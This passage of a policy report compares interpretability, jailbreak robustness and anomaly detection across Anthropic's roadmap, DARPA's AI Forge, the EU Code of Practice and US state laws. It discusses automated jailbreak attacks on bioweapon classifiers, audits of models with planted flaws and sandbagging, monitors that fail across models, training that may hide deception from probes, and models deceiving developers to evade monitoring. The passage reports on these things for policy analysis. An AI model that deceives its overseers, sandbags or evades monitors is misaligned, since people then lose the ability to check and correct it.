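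The public roadmap has no replacement goal for how many problems interpretability should detect. Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities since Amodei's essay. It says it wants to identify problems that are hard to see from outside, but gives no date.

Detection of "most model problems" is also hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Researchers can partly work around this by testing whether audits find flaws planted in a model. In the AuditBench study, white-box tools raised the average success rate by less than 7 percentage points even on the group of models where they helped most. Those tests used an older open model and a small auditing agent, so Anthropic's own tools may do better on Claude. Anthropic's tools did find the root cause of one planted flaw without access to the training data, but one success falls far short of reliably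 detecting most problems. Anthropic's audits also did not anticipate how severely its models would misbehave in the hacking exercises.

"By 2027" could mean by the start of the year or at some point during it. On the public evidence, Anthropic will miss the earlier date and would need very fast progress to meet the later one. Such progress is possible. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. That could speed up interpretability, but it would also speed up the development of the models it is supposed to check. Amodei's longer-term bet is still unresolved.

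### Other dated goals

Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, a way of testing its safeguards that outperformed the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. It announced in October that an automated system had met this goal early. The system attacked three generations of classifiers guarding against biological weapons, using the same eight questions as the bounty. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounty.

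Better attack tests help developers find weaknesses before others do. They also make past bounty results less reassuring, because people may have missed attacks that a machine can find in two days. But Anthropic compared results question by question, so the announcement does not show that the system found a universal jailbreak. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the company says it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

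Anthropic has two more goals due on 1 January 2027 that resemble anomaly detection in purpose. One is a system that investigates attacks across many users and conversations with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some products. The other is a central record of all critical AI development inside the company, which AI would search for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. Neither goal includes a detection rate or a limit on false alarms, so Anthropic could meet both without showing how much harm the systems catch.

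### Where the research effort has gone

Published research has focused much more on interpretability and adversarial training than on anomaly detection. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics published up to July 2025 and labelled each with up to three risks and up to three mitigation strategies.

| Mitigation strategy | Times assigned |
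|---|---|
| All ten mechanistic interpretability categories | 526 |
| of which automated interpretability | 119 |
| of which circuit analysis | 66 |
| of which sparse autoencoders | 26 |
| Adversarial training | 131 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 43 |
| Detecting adversarial examples | 42 |
| Finding backdoors | 29 |
| Outlier detection | 59 |

Outlier detection, the nearest category to anomaly detection, appears less than half as often as adversarial training and about a ninth as often as interpretability. The interpretability total counts labels rather than papers, and a paper could have up to three labels, so the 526 labels could come from as few as 176 papers. One researcher assigned the labels from titles and abstracts, and nobody checked them independently. The collection focuses on AI safety and ethics, so it probably omits most of the computer-security research, where anomaly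 detection has a long history.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback accounted for 39% of them, mechanistic interpretability for 24% and robustness for 13%. Anomaly detection had no separate category.

These shares may understate the companies' work on robustness. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, whereas some robustness research could help attackers defeat the defences it describes. The count also predates several Anthropic studies of models with planted flaws, including its auditing games. Only one of the 80 papers was about such models, and the researchers thought this work might progress slowly without outside funding because companies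 had little incentive to do it.

These counts of past research are a poor guide to what specialists in the IAPS survey want next. Agent monitoring ranked 4th in the survey, yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned the label for monitoring models after deployment only 50 times and the one for monitoring chains of thought only 22 times. The two findings are compatible, because $10 million can achieve more in a field where few people work. Agents are also newer than most of the literature.

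Lists of proposed measures provide even less evidence of effectiveness. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database contains 2,206 mitigations from 47 documents published between 2018 and 2026, about half of them in 2025. It records what these documents recommend, and its compilers say it does not show which measures organisations use or how well those measures work. A measure may therefore appear often because documents repeat one another's recommendations, even if nobody has tested it.

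## What governments and companies ask of the three

Governments can fund research on a safety method, recommend it, or require companies to use it. Companies can promise to hold back a model until the method works. Of the three areas, only adversarial robustness has come close to being required by law. Interpretability has mostly received research funding. Few documents mention anomaly detection, although several require monitoring that could include it.

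### Research priorities in Washington

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* has a short passage on interpretability, robustness and AI control (techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend). It notes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; priority for these subjects in the next national AI research plan; and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security weaknesses and other faults.

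Breaking Defense points out that the Plan is not an executive order and only recommends actions, so it does not bind developers. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the proposals are limited to the tools available to the federal government. One of those tools is buying power. In a 2025 commentary for the think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers welcomed the passage because national security agencies can create demand for interpretable, controllable and robust systems. LawAI also expects each of the three recommendations to be useful for the security of frontier AI.

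That passage does not mention anomaly detection. The Action Plan comes closest in its section on critical infrastructure, which says that AI in safety-critical uses should be "instrumented to detect performance shifts" and should alert operators to possible attacks. The section recommends actions for sharing information on threats and weaknesses, but none for building such detectors.

The Plan also encourages American companies to publish model weights, but leaves the decision to them. This fits poorly with its support for robustness, because a developer's filters do not protect a copy that someone else has downloaded.

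### AI Forge

In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched the research programme the Plan had recommended. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The challenges came out of a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA justifies public funding by arguing that companies neglect these problems because they offer no immediate commercial return.

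The programme's guide for researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge*, addresses several weaknesses that tests have exposed. One interpretability challenge is to automate explanations without producing "fluent but unfaithful narratives", which natural language autoencoders sometimes write. Another is to trace failures that develop over many steps without access to the model's internals. On robustness, DARPA thinks that nobody can guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the internet, so it wants ways to limit the damage from poisoned data. It also wants robustness benchmarks credible enough to support certification decisions, which suggests that it considers today's inadequate.

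Several challenges in the guide depend on anomaly detection, although it has no section of its own. Groups of agents should be able to detect and isolate a member that an attacker has taken over. Systems that keep learning after release should distinguish harmless changes in their data from an attack. When a monitor detects an agent departing from its intended behaviour, interpretability tools should provide testable explanations. That last challenge assumes that the monitor works, but in EleutherAI's experiments, detectors that did well on one model often failed on another, which suggests that monitors need research too.

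DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects lasting up to a year. These sums are modest, since ten projects at $3 million would cost $30 million, or 0.6% of the $5 billion price discussed for the interpretability company Goodfire. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, so there is plenty of interest. One-year projects are probably better suited to building tests than to explaining how models reason, which O'Brien and colleagues thought would need larger programmes lasting several years.

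DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle, which adds a fourth area, AI assurance. This area covers checking scientific results that exceed human expertise and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. The interpretability section now begins with predicting failures early enough to act. That is closer to the purpose of anomaly detection than anything in the first list, though the term still doesn't appear in the headings.

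### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these obligations into ten commitments on safety and security. Companies may follow the Code or show that they comply with the Act in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

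Companies that sign must make their safety measures "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. They must test those measures, and the testing must be more thorough the more their case for release depends on the measures. They must also leave a safety margin in case somebody gets around a safeguard or switches it off, and may go ahead only if they find the remaining risk acceptable.

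Together, these rules require tested safeguards before release whenever the risk would be unacceptable without them. But each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code doesn't quantify "sufficiently". AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the word can hardly mean "unbreakable". A regulator that wanted a number could start with measures such as expert hours or FAR.AI's estimated cost of an attack.

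The duty is hardest to meet for developers who publish their models' weights. The Code requires companies to consider their release strategy, and users who download a model can easily remove its trained refusals. These developers would have to show that the model is acceptably safe without those refusals, for example because it never learned the dangerous material.

Interpretability is optional under the Code. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training models to refuse, restricting access, methods for making written reasoning more transparent, and "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which nobody can yet provide for a frontier model. They do not include reading activations. The Code mentions activations under testing, where it says evaluators should have access to them "as appropriate". An evaluator could cite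 that phrase to ask for white-box access, but a company could cite it to argue that such access was unnecessary.

The Code requires companies to monitor their models after release but largely lets them choose the method. Its examples include user feedback, bug bounties, privacy-preserving log analysis, and monitoring of reasoning that users cannot see. Anomaly detection is optional. The Code is more specific about computer security, where it lists intrusion detection on all of a company's networks.

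The Code requires companies to tell the EU's AI Office about developments that affect how well mitigations work, and gives the example of a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. OpenAI has since measured such a change in GPT-6 Astra.

### California, New York and the international report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on companies' own plans. According to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. Developers must also explain how they apply mitigations and review them before deployment. The law sets no minimum resistance to jailbreaks and does not require interpretability or anomaly detection,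 but a company must carry out any robustness test included in its published framework.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deciding whether a model was deceptive or mistaken could depend on its written reasoning or activations. Interpretability might therefore affect whether a company has to report an event, even though the law doesn't require companies to use it.

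New York legislators passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have made evidence about safeguards central to many release decisions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

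The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on technical safeguards and discusses defence in depth. It makes no policy recommendations, so it adds no obligations in any of the three areas.

| Source of the demand | Mechanistic interpretability | Adversarial robustness | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan and AI Forge | A hope, with research funding | A hope, with research funding | Mostly implicit |
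| EU Code, for signatories | An option | A duty, with no numerical standard | An option within a duty to monitor |
| California and New York laws | An option | A duty only so far as the company's own plan includes it | An option, alongside a duty to report incidents |

### What companies promise

Most leading developers say they would hold back a model if they could not manage its risks. METR compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. All 12 describe measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and nine set conditions for halting a planned deployment. Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA set no conditions for halting deployment, although Magic and NVIDIA set them for halting development.

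OpenAI has one of the clearest rules. A model that reaches its "High" threshold for dangerous ability must have "robust and effective safeguards" before deployment, and a model that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The development requirement now applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for hacking. The breach of Hugging Face began in internal tests, which a rule about deployment alone would not cover.

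Interpretability is not among the nine elements that METR found companies' frameworks have in common. Some frameworks cover misalignment, a risk that interpretability might help with, and Google DeepMind's sets thresholds for it, but covering a risk doesn't commit a company to a method of detecting it. Anthropic came closer to such a commitment with its goal, since retired, of including interpretability findings in alignment assessments, though this is much weaker than requiring a model to pass an interpretability test.

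Companies can also rewrite their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a November statement (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). California's law gives the documents containing these promises some legal force, but companies can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons.

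Amodei nevertheless announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. The release pause is the clearest recent case of a developer making release depend on adversarial robustness. The pause is voluntary, and Anthropic will judge for itself when the filters are good enough. An outside test with a pass mark published in advance would make that decision easier to trust.

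### The two models withdrawn in June

The US government has more influence over model releases than the Action Plan alone suggests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements and had renegotiated them.

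An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

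These events do not establish that weak safeguards were a reason for the withdrawal. The government may have acted because of what the models could do, however well their filters worked. If it acted because the filters were weak, developers in later cases could get a model back on the market by improving them, and robustness would in effect have become a legal condition of release. Better filters might make no difference if the government objected to the models' abilities.

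In early November, the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Without a published standard, developers know less about what to improve, and outsiders can't judge whether a decision followed from the test results.

### Four uses for a technical result

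A test result can serve as a condition of release, evidence in a safety case, material for an outside audit, or a trigger for reporting an incident. A method too unreliable for one of these uses may be good enough for another.

| Use | Accuracy | Standard | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of release | Few errors in either direction | A pass mark fixed in advance | The exact version due for release |
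| Evidence in a safety case | Known error rates, even if they are fairly high | A statement of what would undermine the argument | The underlying data, for reviewers |
| Outside audit | Moderate, since auditors can follow up their findings | Independence and freedom to publish | Weights, activations, training data and logs |
| Trigger for a report | Few missed incidents; staff can screen out false alarms | A definition of a reportable event and a deadline | Complete logs that agents cannot alter |

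Suppose that a model may go on sale only if experts fail to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours, and that their chance of finding one is the same in every hour. A very weak model that takes them 7 hours on average would pass about 0.3% of the time (e^(−40/7)). A mediocre one that takes them 20 hours on average would pass about 14% of the time.

The test becomes much less reliable if companies can retake it. A developer that submitted the 20-hour system five times with superficial changes would have about a 52% chance of passing at least once. A regulator would need to limit or count the attempts. It would also have to test the final product, which AISI was unable to do with GPT-5.5.

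A condition based on interpretability would have a more serious weakness. If a company had to keep training a model until a probe found no deception, the training might remove the deception or only make it undetectable to the probe. Interpretability is more useful as a check that developers keep out of training, but a company has less reason to keep it out if it cannot sell the model until the model passes.

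A safety case can use weaker evidence because it combines several kinds, but this helps less when every part of the argument has to be right. If a case depends on three independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. Reviewers therefore need to know each method's error rate. Audits of models with planted flaws have begun to provide this for interpretability, but only for artificial flaws.

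The EU Code usefully requires a company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For Anthropic's justification of Claude Opus 4.6, one such condition would be a model that could reason extensively without writing anything down. A company would have to update its report when a new model met that condition, even if the model had passed all the same tests.

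An outside auditor can benefit from a tool that is often wrong, because a suspicious reading only has to suggest where to look. Auditors mainly need time and access. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. In that time, a team of four working eight-hour days would have 640 person-hours, compared with the 240 that AISI's auditors had in the sandbagging game. Those auditors misjudged most of the models, so more time may not be enough without better methods.

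The Code also protects independent evaluators who study a model after release. Companies must give them free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, may not retaliate against good-faith testing, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. The evaluation before release has a loophole, however, because a company that searches early and finds no qualified outsider may proceed without one if it takes the extra uncertainty into account.

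Of the three, anomaly detection is the best suited to triggering a report, provided that people review the alarms first. A regulator would learn little from hundreds of mostly false alarms, but a company's own staff could read them and report the few real ones.

Reporting deadlines also depend on detection. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026 and came to light in August, so a five-day deadline would not have started for about seven months. A reporting duty is therefore of limited use unless companies are also required to look for incidents and the regulator can check that they do.

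### How much should wait for better methods

One view is that companies should deploy more capable models only as fast as these methods improve. Amodei's objection to deploying extremely capable AI that nobody understands supports a version of this view. Anthropic applied a similar principle to security, alignment and filters in its recent delays. The argument is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible, because fixing the safeguards afterward would be too late.

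Competition is the main practical objection. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. A rule covering every leading developer would presumably postpone them longer, but it would still need a measurable milestone. "No universal jailbreak in 40 hours" would qualify, but nobody can yet measure whether researchers understand a model well enough. For now, this view supports waiting for better filters more clearly than for interpretability.

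Others see the three areas as layers in a larger system. DARPA wants evaluation results to contribute to an assurance case that also includes interpretability, monitoring and containment. With this approach, no single method has to be reliable enough to support the whole case, and Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier shows that layers can work well. But the approach fails when several layers are missing at once, as happened in most of the 2026 incidents. A rule based on layers should therefore require a company that turns one off to show that the others are working.

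A broader objection is that this debate gives technical methods too much attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability alone. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

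Open models match the hacking ability of closed ones within months, so defenders cannot rely on developers' filters for long. Before the Hugging Face breach, a rule requiring OpenAI's staff to stop the run after an alert would probably have helped more than a more accurate detector. In other cases, outsiders such as PyPI and an open-source maintainer limited the damage.

Resilience works less well against harms that spread faster than people can respond, or that nobody notices. PyPI acted too late to protect the machines that had already installed Claude's package. Two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's incidents learned of the activity only because Anthropic had kept its logs and eventually searched them.
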